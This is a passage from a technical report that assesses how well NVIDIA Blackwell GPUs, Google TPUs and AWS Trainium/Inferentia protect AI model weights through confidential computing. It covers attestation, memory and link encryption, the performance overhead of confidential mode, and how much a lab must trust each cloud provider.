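On bare metal, the lab itself controls the host operating system, so the main remaining threats are the provider's physical access and its remote management tools. NVIDIA's overview does not list the GPUs, CPUs or drivers that the mode requires, or explain how the lab can verify that nobody tampered with the machine before the lab took over. Until NVIDIA documents these points, an outsider cannot judge whether bare metal protects weights as well as a CVM does.

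### Beyond one server

A server with eight B300s can hold a model of roughly two trillion parameters at one byte per parameter, with a little space left for working data. Yin and Wang measured 267 GiB of usable memory on each GPU, or about 2.3 TB per server. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their models' sizes, so it is unclear how many would fit.

Training needs far more GPUs than one server holds, so many servers share the work and must regularly exchange gradients, the corrections they have calculated for the weights. They normally do this with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing, because the network card is outside the protected area.

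The alternative is to send data through the bounce buffer and the CVM on the sending server, then through the same steps in reverse on the receiving one. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured 12 GB/s for ordinary copies from GPU to CPU in confidential mode, while a 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 GB/s. The GPUs could therefore spend much of their time waiting, though software can hide some of the delay by continuing to calculate during a transfer.

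NVIDIA does not appear to have lifted the restriction. The 2026 notes for its container package do not mention a change, and Yin and Wang left networking between servers for later work. Asad and Grunseid (2026) did not measure it either in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and they considered it structurally harder than communication within a server. Confidential training across thousands of GPUs therefore has no documented fast path and has not been publicly demonstrated.

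Serving a model across several servers is easier. A developer can place consecutive groups of layers on different servers, so that only the activations at each boundary cross the network, and software in the CVMs can encrypt them. A Rubin rack would reduce the need for this network encryption, since its 72 GPUs could communicate over encrypted NVLink, but a frontier training run would still span many racks.

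### Why confidential mode slows a model down

The GPU's own calculations run at almost normal speed. Yin and Wang timed a large matrix multiplication on a B300 and got 99.8% of the usual rate. The overhead comes from communication and takes three main forms.

One source of slowdown is the delay on every command from the CPU. Asad and Grunseid found that launching a single operation on a B200 took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, they counted about 185 launches for each step of generating a token, which is a word or part of a word. At 12 extra microseconds each, those launches should add 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the measured slowdown of 2.28.

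Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays after a single command. In Asad and Grunseid's simplified test program, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long without a graph, but only 4% longer with one. Real serving software usually records the sequence in pieces, so it gets only part of the benefit.

Confidential mode also adds a delay between steps. After each step, the CPU must read back the token the GPU chose. Normally it prepares the next step while this small copy runs in the background. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program that requested it, so the GPU sits idle. NVIDIA's changes to SGLang, another serving program, move the waiting to a separate thread. Yin and Wang found a simpler remedy for vLLM, which is to turn off a feature that normally speeds it up. This recovered 57% of the lost performance.

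Using several GPUs adds further overhead on the links between them. Asad and Grunseid measured 10% to 18% lower NVLink bandwidth on B200s, and small transfers took about four times as long. They attribute this to encryption. Verma and Drean found nearly the same fixed delay on Hopper GPUs, which do not encrypt NVLink, and concluded that most of it comes from setting up each transfer in firmware. Their comparison is good evidence that the encryption itself adds little overhead.

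Blackwell's confidential mode also disables multicast, which lets the switches do part of the adding in an all-reduce, because the switches can't add numbers they can't read. Verma and Drean give this as one reason Hopper servers lose less speed. But NVIDIA's August 2025 notes list multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe too, so Hopper's advantage here may be smaller than Verma and Drean suggest.

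### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at "up to 98%" of normal performance. In July 2026, NVIDIA published the measurements behind this figure. It ran Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with a patched version of SGLang, varying the prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests, from 4 to 256. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%.

The average loss over the 14 settings was 3.9%, and only two of them lost 2% or less. The headline therefore reflects favourable conditions, although even the largest loss was modest. NVIDIA promises figures for the wait before the first token but leaves them out of its table. The baseline without confidential mode also didn't use an SGLang option that speeds up communication between GPUs, so the loss might have been larger against a fully tuned unprotected server.

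Asad and Grunseid tested the same model on eight B200s, also with a patched SGLang. The loss was 11.1% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 1.9% at 32,000. In a setting much like NVIDIA's, with 32 simultaneous requests and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, they measured a loss of 8.3%, compared with NVIDIA's 1.0%. Answer length may explain much of the difference, since their answers were 256 tokens long and NVIDIA's were 1,024. In their tests of another model, the loss fell from 14.4% to about 1% as answers grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

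| Test | Hardware and software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, serving | B300 server, patched SGLang | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, serving the same model | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | 1.9% to 11.1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, serving a small model | One B200, standard SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| Yin and Wang, serving at full load | One B300, standard vLLM | 13% to 28% |
| Verma and Drean, serving a very large model | Eight B300s, standard vLLM | 30% to 48% |
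| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10% to 13% |
| Verma and Drean, training | Eight B300s | 21% to 30% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models and workloads differ. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once. All three outside teams work for companies in the confidential AI business, which gives them a reason to prefer small losses, but each reported large losses in some configurations.

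Across these tests, servers with adapted software and many simultaneous users lose little performance, while those with standard software lose much more, especially when handling one request at a time. In Verma and Drean's worst case, the time between tokens more than doubled. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, raised their single-GPU overhead from about 21–26% to about 70%. These results show that speed often depends on changes to the serving software, even if customers can move a model into a protected enclave without changing code, as NVIDIA's overview says.

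Confidential computing slows training more than well-tuned serving, even inside one server. Verma and Drean found a smaller slowdown when they updated all of a model's weights than when they trained only a small added set. Updating all the weights involves more calculation for each exchange of data, so the overhead takes up a smaller share of the time.

### Loading the weights

Confidential mode slows transfers from the CPU to the GPU, which matters most when a model loads. Yin and Wang measured 11.26 GB/s from CPU to GPU on a B300 in confidential mode, compared with 55.48 GB/s without it. At those rates, loading 397 GB would take about 35 seconds instead of 7.

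These figures assume a single stream of data and software that keeps it full. Eight GPUs can load their shares in parallel, each over its own encrypted connection. At 10 GB/s per GPU, loading would take about 5 seconds at best, if storage could supply the data fast enough.

Loading can take far longer with software that isn't adapted to confidential mode. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with vLLM's standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with one they had adapted. If loading time grows in proportion to model size, Qwen3.5-397B would take about 30 minutes with the standard loader and 52 seconds with the adapted one. A slow start matters little for a model that then runs for weeks, but more for an operator that switches between models or has to replace a failed server quickly.

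### Where customers can get it

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell confidential virtual machines with a single H100. In July 2026, Google added machines with the RTX PRO 6000 in preview, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026). Each of these GPUs has 96 GB of memory, so they suit smaller models. NVIDIA has announced that Apple also uses confidential NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud for its Private Cloud Compute service.

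In March 2026, Corvex described itself as among the first providers to reach production with eight Blackwell GPUs connected by encrypted links. Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, sells access to models that it runs in enclaves, so its customers do not have to manage the hardware. A developer can also send its model weights to a customer's data centre. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights deployed this way.

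## Do Google's TPUs support confidential computing?

None of the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google rents to customers supports confidential computing yet. In November 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, a system that will support it, but has not said when customers can use it. Google also runs its own Gemini models on TPUs in a locked-down environment that it compares to a trusted execution environment (TEE). Auditors hired by Google have reviewed that environment, but outsiders cannot check it themselves.

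TPUs are AI chips that Google designs. They power Gemini, Search, Photos and Maps, and other AI developers, including Anthropic, use them too. Google also usually operates the data centres where TPUs run, so it matters a great deal who checks the attestation.

### What customers can rent

elsiejang1 reports that a Google representative at a Confidential Computing Consortium workshop in October 2025 confirmed that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and said that more demand might put it on Google's roadmap. Two blog posts about Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, had suggested that the feature already existed. Ironwood has some of the parts: a root of trust on the chip, secure boot, and protection for its test and debugging functions. These don't by themselves stop the host from reading the chip's memory.

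That is one person's account of a conversation, but it is consistent with Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, which states, "You can't attach TPUs to Confidential VM instances." The restriction was still in place in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. A lab that rents Ironwood therefore has to run its software in an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can read. The weights pass through that memory on their way to the TPU, so they would be exposed even if the TPU were perfectly isolated.

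All the confidential accelerators Google rents out are made by NVIDIA. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, June 2026) describes Google Cloud's range and names only NVIDIA chips. The H100 comes with Intel's TDX and the RTX PRO 6000 with AMD's SEV, according to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*. The RTX PRO 6000 machine left preview on 7 August, according to Google Cloud's release notes.

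Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the product page for the whole range, mentions confidential computing for only one system.

| TPU | Status in November 2026 | Confidential computing for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Trillium (sixth generation) | Generally available | None documented |
| Ironwood (seventh generation) | Generally available | None documented |
| TPU 8t, for large-scale training | Coming soon | None documented |
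| TPU 8i and 8i Max, for running models | Coming soon | None documented |
| TPU 8tx, for confidential inference and small-scale training | Coming soon | Announced |

### How Google protects its own TPUs

Google's strongest evidence that a TPU can work like a TEE is Private AI Compute, which it launched in November 2025 to handle phone requests that need a larger model than the phone can run. The first uses were Magic Cue's suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries in the Recorder app, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*.

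Google designed the system to protect users' data, and promises that not even Google can see it. It makes no such promise about model weights, but keeping administrators out of the TPU machines should also make it harder for them to copy the weights there.

Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes two kinds of protected machine. Ordinary processing runs in confidential virtual machines (CVMs) on AMD CPUs. Gemini runs on a "hardened TPU platform", whose privacy and security Google calls "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). The platform relies on TPU hardware that Google calls the Titanium Intelligence Enclave, available since the Trillium generation. Google does not explain how the enclave separates the TPU's memory from the host, or whether it encrypts the link between them.

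Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the system. The resulting report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), gives many details of how a request travels.

1. The phone obtains an anonymous token, which shows that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. It then connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides its internet address from Google's servers.
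2. The phone opens an encrypted session with a frontend server, which runs in a CVM. The phone's software already contains the public key for this session. The private key stays in Keystore, Google's internal service for storing keys.
3. Keystore uses the private key on the frontend server's behalf only if the server presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.
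4. The frontend server passes the request to another CVM, which chooses a TPU machine. At each step, the two machines check each other's credentials before they exchange data. Google issues credentials only to machines whose attestation matches its internal reference values.
5. The TPU machine decrypts the request and runs Gemini on it.
6. Another server, also in a CPU enclave, checks the answer against Google's policies. The answer then returns to the phone, and the system discards the user's data when the session ends.

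The phone trusts the frontend server, which trusts the next machine, and so on, so the phone never checks the TPU directly. Google calls this transitive trust.

Attestation starts with Titan, a Google-designed security chip that serves as the company's hardware root of trust. Attestation covers the software from the first code that Google can change up to the operating system. At the factory, Google installs keys tied to Titan. A server that passes attestation receives another secret key, and phones communicate only with servers that can prove they control that key.

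Google also removed shell access, which lets an administrator run any program on a machine from a command line. Google says this includes the TPU machines and that there is no override, even in an emergency. Administrators have wider permissions while a machine is being set up or repaired. Google told NCC Group that using these permissions requires a fresh installation and that they give no access to data while the service is running. NCC Group found the permission lists reasonable but did not test how Google enforces them.

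Removing the shell makes a host safer by limiting what its administrators can do. The firewall on an NVIDIA GPU must protect the weights even when an attacker fully controls the host, which is harder. The Titanium Intelligence Enclave may also protect the weights from such a host, but Google has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge whether it does.

Google publishes a cryptographic digest, a kind of fingerprint, of each application program before the program handles users' requests. If Google quietly replaced a program, the replacement's digest would not match the published one. But outsiders cannot tell from the published digests what a program does or which program a particular server is running. To check both, they would need to inspect the program and see signed attestation from the server. In November 2025, Google said it planned to let experts inspect the attestation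 evidence in future releases.

### What the outside review covered

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, mostly between April and September 2025. They spent 21 days on the overall architecture, 20 on attestation and encryption between servers, 44 on other selected components and 15 on the public report.

The hardened TPU platform was in scope only for the architecture review. The consultants' detailed work focused on the surrounding software, including the frontend server, the relay and the log of approved programs. They did not report any attempt to break into a TPU or read its memory. The scope excluded AMD's SEV-SNP platform and the phone apps. The review is therefore weak evidence about the chip's isolation, though it is useful for assessing the service's design.

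Anderson and colleagues reported 11 findings, rating three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk findings were flaws that could let an attacker disrupt the service by exhausting a program's memory or other resources. The third was that someone who could see when phones requested tokens and when queries arrived might be able to match a query to a user, especially when few people were using the service. Google replied that the large number of users makes such matching difficult.

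Some of the checks depended on Google's cooperation. The consultants lacked permission to check for themselves whether a crash would save a copy of users' data, so they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs. They also did what they call a light-touch review of more than 370 connections to other Google services.

Overall, they concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". A single rogue administrator should not be able to get the data, even with control of the hypervisor on many servers. But Google as a company could have Borg Prime issue false tokens to an altered frontend server, which would send copies of the data elsewhere.

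The consultants consider this unavoidable because any chip designer, including NVIDIA, could build in a hidden way to extract data. But the chip maker does not also have to run the data centre and check the attestation. When Google hosts an NVIDIA GPU, it cannot forge the GPU's attestation report without NVIDIA's keys.

### Why it matters who does the checking

In an ordinary key release, the owner of the weights checks the attestation. In Private AI Compute, Google designs the TPU and the Titan chip, chooses the reference values, runs the checking service and releases the keys. If Google's checks were dishonest or compromised, outsiders would have no independent evidence of it.

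According to the NCC Group report, external auditors needed access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could verify whether someone had compromised the service. The audit procedure was also unfinished. Its instructions did not explain how to confirm that the right keys had signed a program, so a program signed with an attacker's key could have passed the audit.

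This matters less for Gemini because Google owns both the weights and the machines. Google's main concerns are dishonest employees and intruders, and internal attestation is a sensible defence against both.

When an outside lab rents TPUs, Google's internal controls may well stop the same employee or intruder from stealing the lab's weights, but the lab has to take Google's word for it. The lab also has no technical protection if Google decides to copy the weights or a government orders it to. The TPU provides no signed report of its state, so the lab can't check one before releasing the decryption key. The lab has to rely on Google's reputation, their contract and whatever audits Google allows. Some labs may find that enough, but it isn't confidential computing as the Consortium defines it.

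This also explains why Google's statements seem to contradict each other. A Google representative said in October 2025 that TPUs did not support confidential computing, and a month later the company described a TPU platform comparable to a TEE. These statements can both be true if the hardware isolates data well but customers cannot use or verify that isolation.

### How Apple verifies machines in Google's data centres

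Google Cloud already hosts a service, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, in which Apple rather than Google decides what software to trust. Apple introduced the service in 2024 to run AI requests from its devices, at first only on Apple chips. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud for the most demanding requests, according to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

The new machines use Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chip. They run Apple models that Apple and Google built with Gemini technology. In their announcements, neither company explains why the machines use GPUs instead of TPUs.

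In addition to using confidential computing, Apple insists on being able to inspect the host's software and firmware, because an attacker who controls them might still learn something through side channels. Apple and Google therefore built an open-source software stack for the host, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, which makes it harder to slip in an altered machine. For components that could leak user data, the software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who corrupted one vendor's chip would still have to defeat another's. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

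Apple promised to publish all the programs for inspection and give security researchers access to live machines. It planned to phase in the full protections during a preview over the summer, so its June announcement describes the finished design, which may not match what was running at the time.

Like Private AI Compute, the service aims to protect users' data. But an outside lab could protect its weights in a similar way, by approving the software itself and sending nothing to a machine that fails the check.

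### What Google has announced for TPU 8tx

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" in the highest security level of its Frontier Safety Framework 1.0, published in May 2024, elsiejang1 reports. The framework roughly equates that level with SL5, the top of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. SL5 is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

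Two and a half years later, Google announced its first cloud TPU with confidential computing. In a 9 November 2026 press release from AMD, which supplies the CPUs, Google's head of AI infrastructure, Mark Lohmeyer, said the companies were bringing hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs "for the first time". His statement is also Google's clearest confirmation that earlier cloud TPUs lacked it.

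TPU 8tx is a new system built around an existing chip, the TPU 8t. It has a lower-latency network between the chips and, more importantly for security, a different CPU. The 8t uses Google's own Arm-based Axion processor, whereas the 8tx uses a fifth-generation AMD EPYC. Google has not explained the switch, but TechRadar points out that Google offers CVMs only on AMD and Intel processors. Axion therefore could not provide the CVM that the system needs.

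According to AMD, the system verifies a TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit between the CPU and the TPUs. The verification process resembles TDISP, although AMD does not name the standard, and direct memory access would avoid the bounce buffers that current NVIDIA GPUs need.

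AMD says data inside the TPU has "hardware isolation" while the chip is working, but doesn't mention encryption. This suggests that the 8tx, like the H100, controls access to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but leaves the contents unencrypted. AMD also mentions SEV without saying whether the system uses SEV-SNP, the version that stops a hypervisor from tampering with a virtual machine's memory.

Buyers still lack much of the information they need. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* found no details of attestation, and no price, release date or maximum number of connected chips. Google claims that the security features have almost no effect on performance, but Hardwareluxx's *Google erweitert TPU-Portfolio* notes that the company has published neither benchmarks nor technical details of the encryption and isolation. Performance losses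 on NVIDIA's GPUs vary widely, so Google's claim needs measurements to support it.

Attestation is the most important gap. If customers can verify signed reports from both the AMD processor and the TPU, they can make key release depend on those reports, as they can with an NVIDIA GPU. The AMD processor would also provide a root of trust from a company other than Google. If Google checks the TPU internally and only tells customers that it passed, they will still have to trust Google about the part of the system that holds the weights.

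Google also plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centres, according to TechRadar. Attestation would be useful there even if Google did the checking, because Google could vouch for a machine that someone else operates. A model developer that trusted Google could rely on that assurance to place its weights in a customer's data centre.

Google intends the 8tx for governments and regulated companies, to use for running models, fine-tuning and other small-scale training. For the largest training runs, it recommends the 8t, which can connect 9,600 chips in one cluster and has no documented confidential mode. A lab that trains a frontier model on TPUs would therefore have its weights on unprotected chips for months before it could move them to an 8tx.

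### Answers to the six questions

Support for confidential computing differs between the TPUs that customers can rent, Google's internal service and the system Google has announced. No one outside Google has published a test of the chip's isolation in any of them.

| Question | Trillium and Ironwood, as rented | Private AI Compute | TPU 8tx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own root of trust and secure boot? | Yes for Ironwood | Yes, based on Titan | Likely; AMD says the system verifies each TPU's identity |
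| Host blocked from the accelerator's memory? | Not documented | Google says the protection is comparable to a TEE, without details | Announced, without details |
| Encrypted link to the CPU? | Not documented | Encrypted between servers; not documented inside the TPU machine | Announced |
| Encrypted links between accelerators? | Not documented | Not documented | Unclear from AMD's description |
| Attestation that an outside customer can verify? | No | No; Google checks it internally and admits selected auditors | Not yet documented |
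| Encrypted memory? | None documented | Google mentions memory encryption but does not say whether it covers HBM | Announced for the CPU's memory only |

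## What do AWS Trainium and Inferentia offer?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs Trainium chips for training and running AI models, and Inferentia chips for running them. AWS documents no trusted execution environment (TEE) inside either chip. It relies on the server platform around them, the Nitro System. AWS says this platform gives its staff no way to read customers' data. Since September 2025, customers have also been able to verify the software on many of these servers before releasing a decryption key, but this check doesn't cover the accelerator.

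### How Nitro keeps AWS staff out

AWS spent about ten years moving much of the host's work off the CPU and onto separate hardware. According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, Nitro Cards now handle network and disk traffic, and a Nitro Security Chip serves as the server's hardware root of trust. The CPU still runs the Nitro Hypervisor, a small program that divides memory and processor cores among the virtual machines, which AWS calls instances.

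The Nitro hypervisor has no command line, remote login or interactive debugger, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), a talk by AWS vice president Wilson. Staff who need to repair a server can only send requests to a limited set of administrative interfaces, which authenticate and log every request. AWS says none of these interfaces gives access to customer data, and even its most privileged operators cannot bypass the restriction. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's components never open outgoing connections during normal operation. They wait for a command, carry it out and return the result.

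The hypervisor sets up a direct connection between an instance and its accelerator, so data sent to a Trainium chip does not have to pass through a host operating system that an administrator could tamper with. AWS says its operators also have no mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU. AWSInsider (2024) quotes a version of this promise that names Trainium and Inferentia. AWS has also written the limits on operator access into its service terms.

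### What AWS means by confidential computing

Since around 2021, AWS has defined confidential computing as the use of "specialized hardware and associated firmware" to protect customers' code and data from outside access during processing. Unlike the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, AWS's doesn't require a TEE or attestation, so a machine can qualify even if customers can't verify its protections. AWS can therefore describe its confidential computing as "always on" for every Nitro instance.

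AWS also separates two aims. The first, which it considers more important, is to protect data from the cloud operator. The second is to let customers protect data from their own staff, or work on shared data with organisations they don't fully trust. Three AWS features serve these aims and are easy to confuse.

| Feature | Launched | What it adds | Accelerator | Signed proof for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
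| Nitro isolation | 2017 | Keeps out AWS staff and other customers | Included, according to AWS | None |
| Nitro Enclaves | 2020 | Keeps out the customer's own administrators | Outside the enclave | Of the enclave's software |
| EC2 instance attestation | 2025 | Lets the customer verify a whole instance | Usable, but missing from the report | Of the instance's software |

A Nitro Enclave is a small, separate machine attached to a customer's instance, with its own CPU cores and memory. It has no storage or ordinary network connection, and even the instance's most privileged user cannot log in to it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 高速コンピューティングインスタンスの仕様*, the Japanese edition of its specifications for accelerator instances, lists Inferentia2 and Trainium2 servers as supporting Nitro Enclaves. A customer can therefore create an enclave on the server's CPU, but the accelerators stay outside it. AWS has shown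 how to run a medical language model entirely within an enclave, but a CPU is too slow for a frontier model.

EC2 instance attestation avoids this problem by checking the whole instance, so the software it verifies can use the accelerators. (EC2 is AWS's service for renting instances.) AWS launched it on 23 September 2025 for ordinary instances and for those with AI chips or GPUs (AWS, 2025). Before then, customers could set up an instance that locked out their own administrators, but AWS acknowledged that customers had no way to verify that a given instance was set up like this.

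### Releasing a key to a Trainium server

The procedure in AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* resembles the general key release described earlier, with AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) as the key server. For a model on Trainium2, it would work as follows.

1. The developer builds an attestable machine image, which contains the operating system and all the software for serving the model. The image's file system is read-only. A tool computes the reference measurements that an instance started from this image should produce.
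2. The developer encrypts the weights, then encrypts the key to the weights with a second key that KMS holds. A policy on this second key allows KMS to use it only for requests that carry the right measurements.
3. The developer starts a Trainium2 instance from the image. NitroTPM, a security module that Nitro provides to the instance, records a hash of the boot program. The boot program itself contains hashes that stop it loading any altered files, so a single measurement covers the whole image.
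4. Software in the instance creates a pair of keys and asks NitroTPM for an attestation document. The document contains the measurements and the public key, and the Nitro Hypervisor signs it.
5. KMS validates the document and compares its measurements with the policy. If they match, KMS decrypts the key to the weights and encrypts it again with the public key from the document. Only the attested instance can open the reply.
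6. The instance decrypts the weights in its own memory and loads them onto the Trainium chips.

Alex Graf and Sudhir of AWS, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, demonstrated a similar key release for a language-model application.

The developer can write a policy that requires an exact boot program and start-up command, but then every software update needs a new policy. The policy can instead accept any image signed with the developer's certificate. This is more convenient, but an old image with a known flaw will still pass until the developer changes the certificate.

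AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists every measurement in the attestation document, and none covers an accelerator. A developer can therefore confirm that its own software started correctly, but gets no signed evidence of the Trainium chip's identity, firmware or security settings. An NVIDIA GPU supplies all three in a report signed with its own key.

The document also does not show changes to AWS's firmware. Two of its measurements nominally describe the earliest boot code, which AWS controls, but AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update the code without breaking customers' policies. The list has no measurement of the Nitro Hypervisor either. The measurements describe the instance as it started, so they do not change if an intruder later breaks into the running software.

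In this procedure, AWS runs the server, signs the report, checks it and releases the key. A developer can instead keep the key on a server outside AWS, but must then write software to receive and validate the documents. This stops AWS from using the key in KMS, but does not protect the key if the hypervisor signs a false report.

NitroTPM support varies by generation. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists Trainium2 and both generations of Inferentia, but not the original Trainium. AWS's specifications exclude the smallest Trainium2 instance, which has one chip. Trainium3 appears in neither document, although AWS announced its servers in December 2025, so attestation on the newest generation is undocumented.

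### What the chips encrypt

AWS does not document memory encryption for any Trainium or Inferentia chip. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* describes it only for CPUs, including those in the Trainium1, Trainium2 and Inferentia2 servers. This gives model weights some protection against physical attacks while they are in the CPU's memory, but they lose that protection when they move to the accelerator. The CPU encryption is also weaker than that of a confidential virtual machine (CVM), because it does not stop the hypervisor from reading the memory.

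AWS also does not document whether the link between the CPU and the accelerator is encrypted. It calls the connection secure, but describes only how the hypervisor isolates it from other customers. Someone with a bus analyser might be able to read the model weights as they load.

The links between chips matter more on Trainium than on most NVIDIA servers because AWS connects so many chips. NeuronLink, AWS's equivalent of NVLink, connects 64 chips in a Trainium2 UltraServer, a group of servers that works as one machine. A Trainium3 UltraServer has up to 144 chips and 20.7 TB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). This is about nine times the memory of a server with eight B300s, and it can hold a far larger model than any documented confidential NVIDIA system can.

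AWS suggested in April 2024 that it would protect these links. It announced plans for an "end-to-end encrypted flow" on Trainium2 and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and said that both offered secure communications between devices. AWS has since delivered part of the plan with instance attestation, which lets customers release keys to accelerator instances. But AWS does not say in its public descriptions of Trainium2 and Trainium3 that NeuronLink encrypts its traffic.

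According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's network for large clusters, encrypts all traffic between servers without slowing it down. This is useful for training, since NVIDIA's confidential mode has no documented fast path between servers. However, AWS's Nitro hardware handles the data in readable form before encrypting it. The encryption therefore protects the data from someone who taps a cable, but it does not reduce the customer's dependence on AWS.

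AWS's next chips may not change much for confidential computing. At its December 2026 conference, AWS presented Trainium3SR, which generates a model's answers after an ordinary Trainium3 has processed the prompt. It stores data in memory built into the processor instead of HBM, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*. That might make the weights harder to tap, though Hardwareluxx presents it as a way to increase speed. The first Trainium4 servers are due in the second half of 2027. Hardwareluxx gives details about speed, memory and efficiency but doesn't mention a TEE.

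### NVIDIA's confidential mode on AWS

AWS also rents out NVIDIA's H100, H200, B200 and B300 GPUs, all of which have a confidential computing mode. AWS does not document that mode for any of its instances, and its specifications show no obvious way to use it.

The mode needs a confidential VM, but AWS's specifications list SEV-SNP as unsupported on every accelerator instance, and its data protection page does not mention TDX. AWS offers SEV-SNP on some ordinary AMD servers, such as the c6a type listed in *Find EC2 instance types that support AMD SEV-SNP*. Its H100 servers also have AMD processors, so the limitation probably comes from AWS's platform rather than the CPU.

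NVIDIA's "confidential bare metal" is no easier to use on AWS, because the specifications show that AWS rents these GPU servers only with its hypervisor. A lab that wants to verify an NVIDIA GPU through NVIDIA's own attestation would therefore have to do so elsewhere, such as on Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud.

This could change with NVIDIA's Rubin generation. AWS made its first Vera Rubin servers available in December 2026, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. AWS has not yet documented whether customers can turn on the rack-scale protection NVIDIA has announced.

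### What others have checked

NCC Group reviewed Nitro in 2023 and, according to Wilson, affirmed all of AWS's security claims about the system. NCC Group describes the scope as the design of the administrative interfaces and the processes for developing and managing them. The review supports AWS's claim that its staff have no ordinary way to access the system. It is weak evidence about Trainium hardware, and it predates both Trainium2 and instance attestation.

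AWS has since produced stronger evidence for one part of the system. In 2026, it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, with a 330,000-line mathematical proof that a computer can check. Wilson says the proof shows that the code behaves as specified and allows no unauthorised flow of information between virtual machines.

That rules out many of the programming errors that let attackers escape from one virtual machine into another. But the proof, like any proof about software, assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled. Wilson does not say which instance types use the engine, so it may not yet protect Trainium servers. Customers also cannot confirm that their server runs the proven code, because the attestation document does not include a measurement of the hypervisor.

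No one outside AWS has published a test of whether a hostile host could read a Trainium or Inferentia chip's memory.

### Is it enough to remove operator access?

AWS's approach covers every Nitro instance and whole training clusters. Customers don't have to change their code, and they avoid the slowdown of NVIDIA's confidential mode. Dishonest employees and intruders with an employee's password are among the most likely people to steal weights from inside a cloud company. If Nitro works as AWS describes, neither has a command that would copy the weights.

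The main objection is that customers must still trust AWS's hardware and firmware. Wilson accepts a version of this objection, saying that "Confidential Computing fundamentally requires trust". Every design, including NVIDIA's, requires trusting a manufacturer.

But Nitro requires more trust in the cloud company than NVIDIA's design does. The trusted computing base includes the hypervisor on a Trainium server, but not in a CVM with a confidential GPU. AWS documents nothing in the accelerator that would stop a compromised hypervisor from reading the weights. AWS has made the hypervisor small and hard to attack, which makes a compromise less likely but does not limit the damage if one happens.

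The statement that no mechanism exists applies only to the firmware AWS runs today. If AWS added a way in, by choice or because a government forced it to, the attestation document would look the same. AWS would be breaking its service terms, but enforcing them would not recover weights already copied.

A lab also depends on AWS to protect against physical attacks. Without documented encryption of the HBM, the CPU link or NeuronLink, the main defence against someone who can open a server is the security of the building. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that AWS strictly controls access at the perimeter and entrances. This should stop most thieves, but a lab has to trust AWS's description of these controls.

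A lab that trusts AWS as a company but fears individual insiders can reasonably put its weights on Trainium2, especially if it ties key release to its own software image. Such a lab can check more on AWS than on Google's hardened TPU platform, which outside customers cannot verify at all. Trainium does not yet offer technical protection against AWS itself, or against a state able to compromise AWS's firmware.

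### Answers to the six questions

| Question | Answer for Trainium and Inferentia | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Own root of trust and secure boot? | Not documented for the accelerator; the server has the Nitro Security Chip | AWS documents the server's root of trust |
| Host blocked from the accelerator's memory? | AWS staff have no access, according to AWS, but the hypervisor must be trusted | AWS's statements; NCC Group reviewed the administrative interfaces |
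| Encrypted link to the CPU? | Not documented | None |
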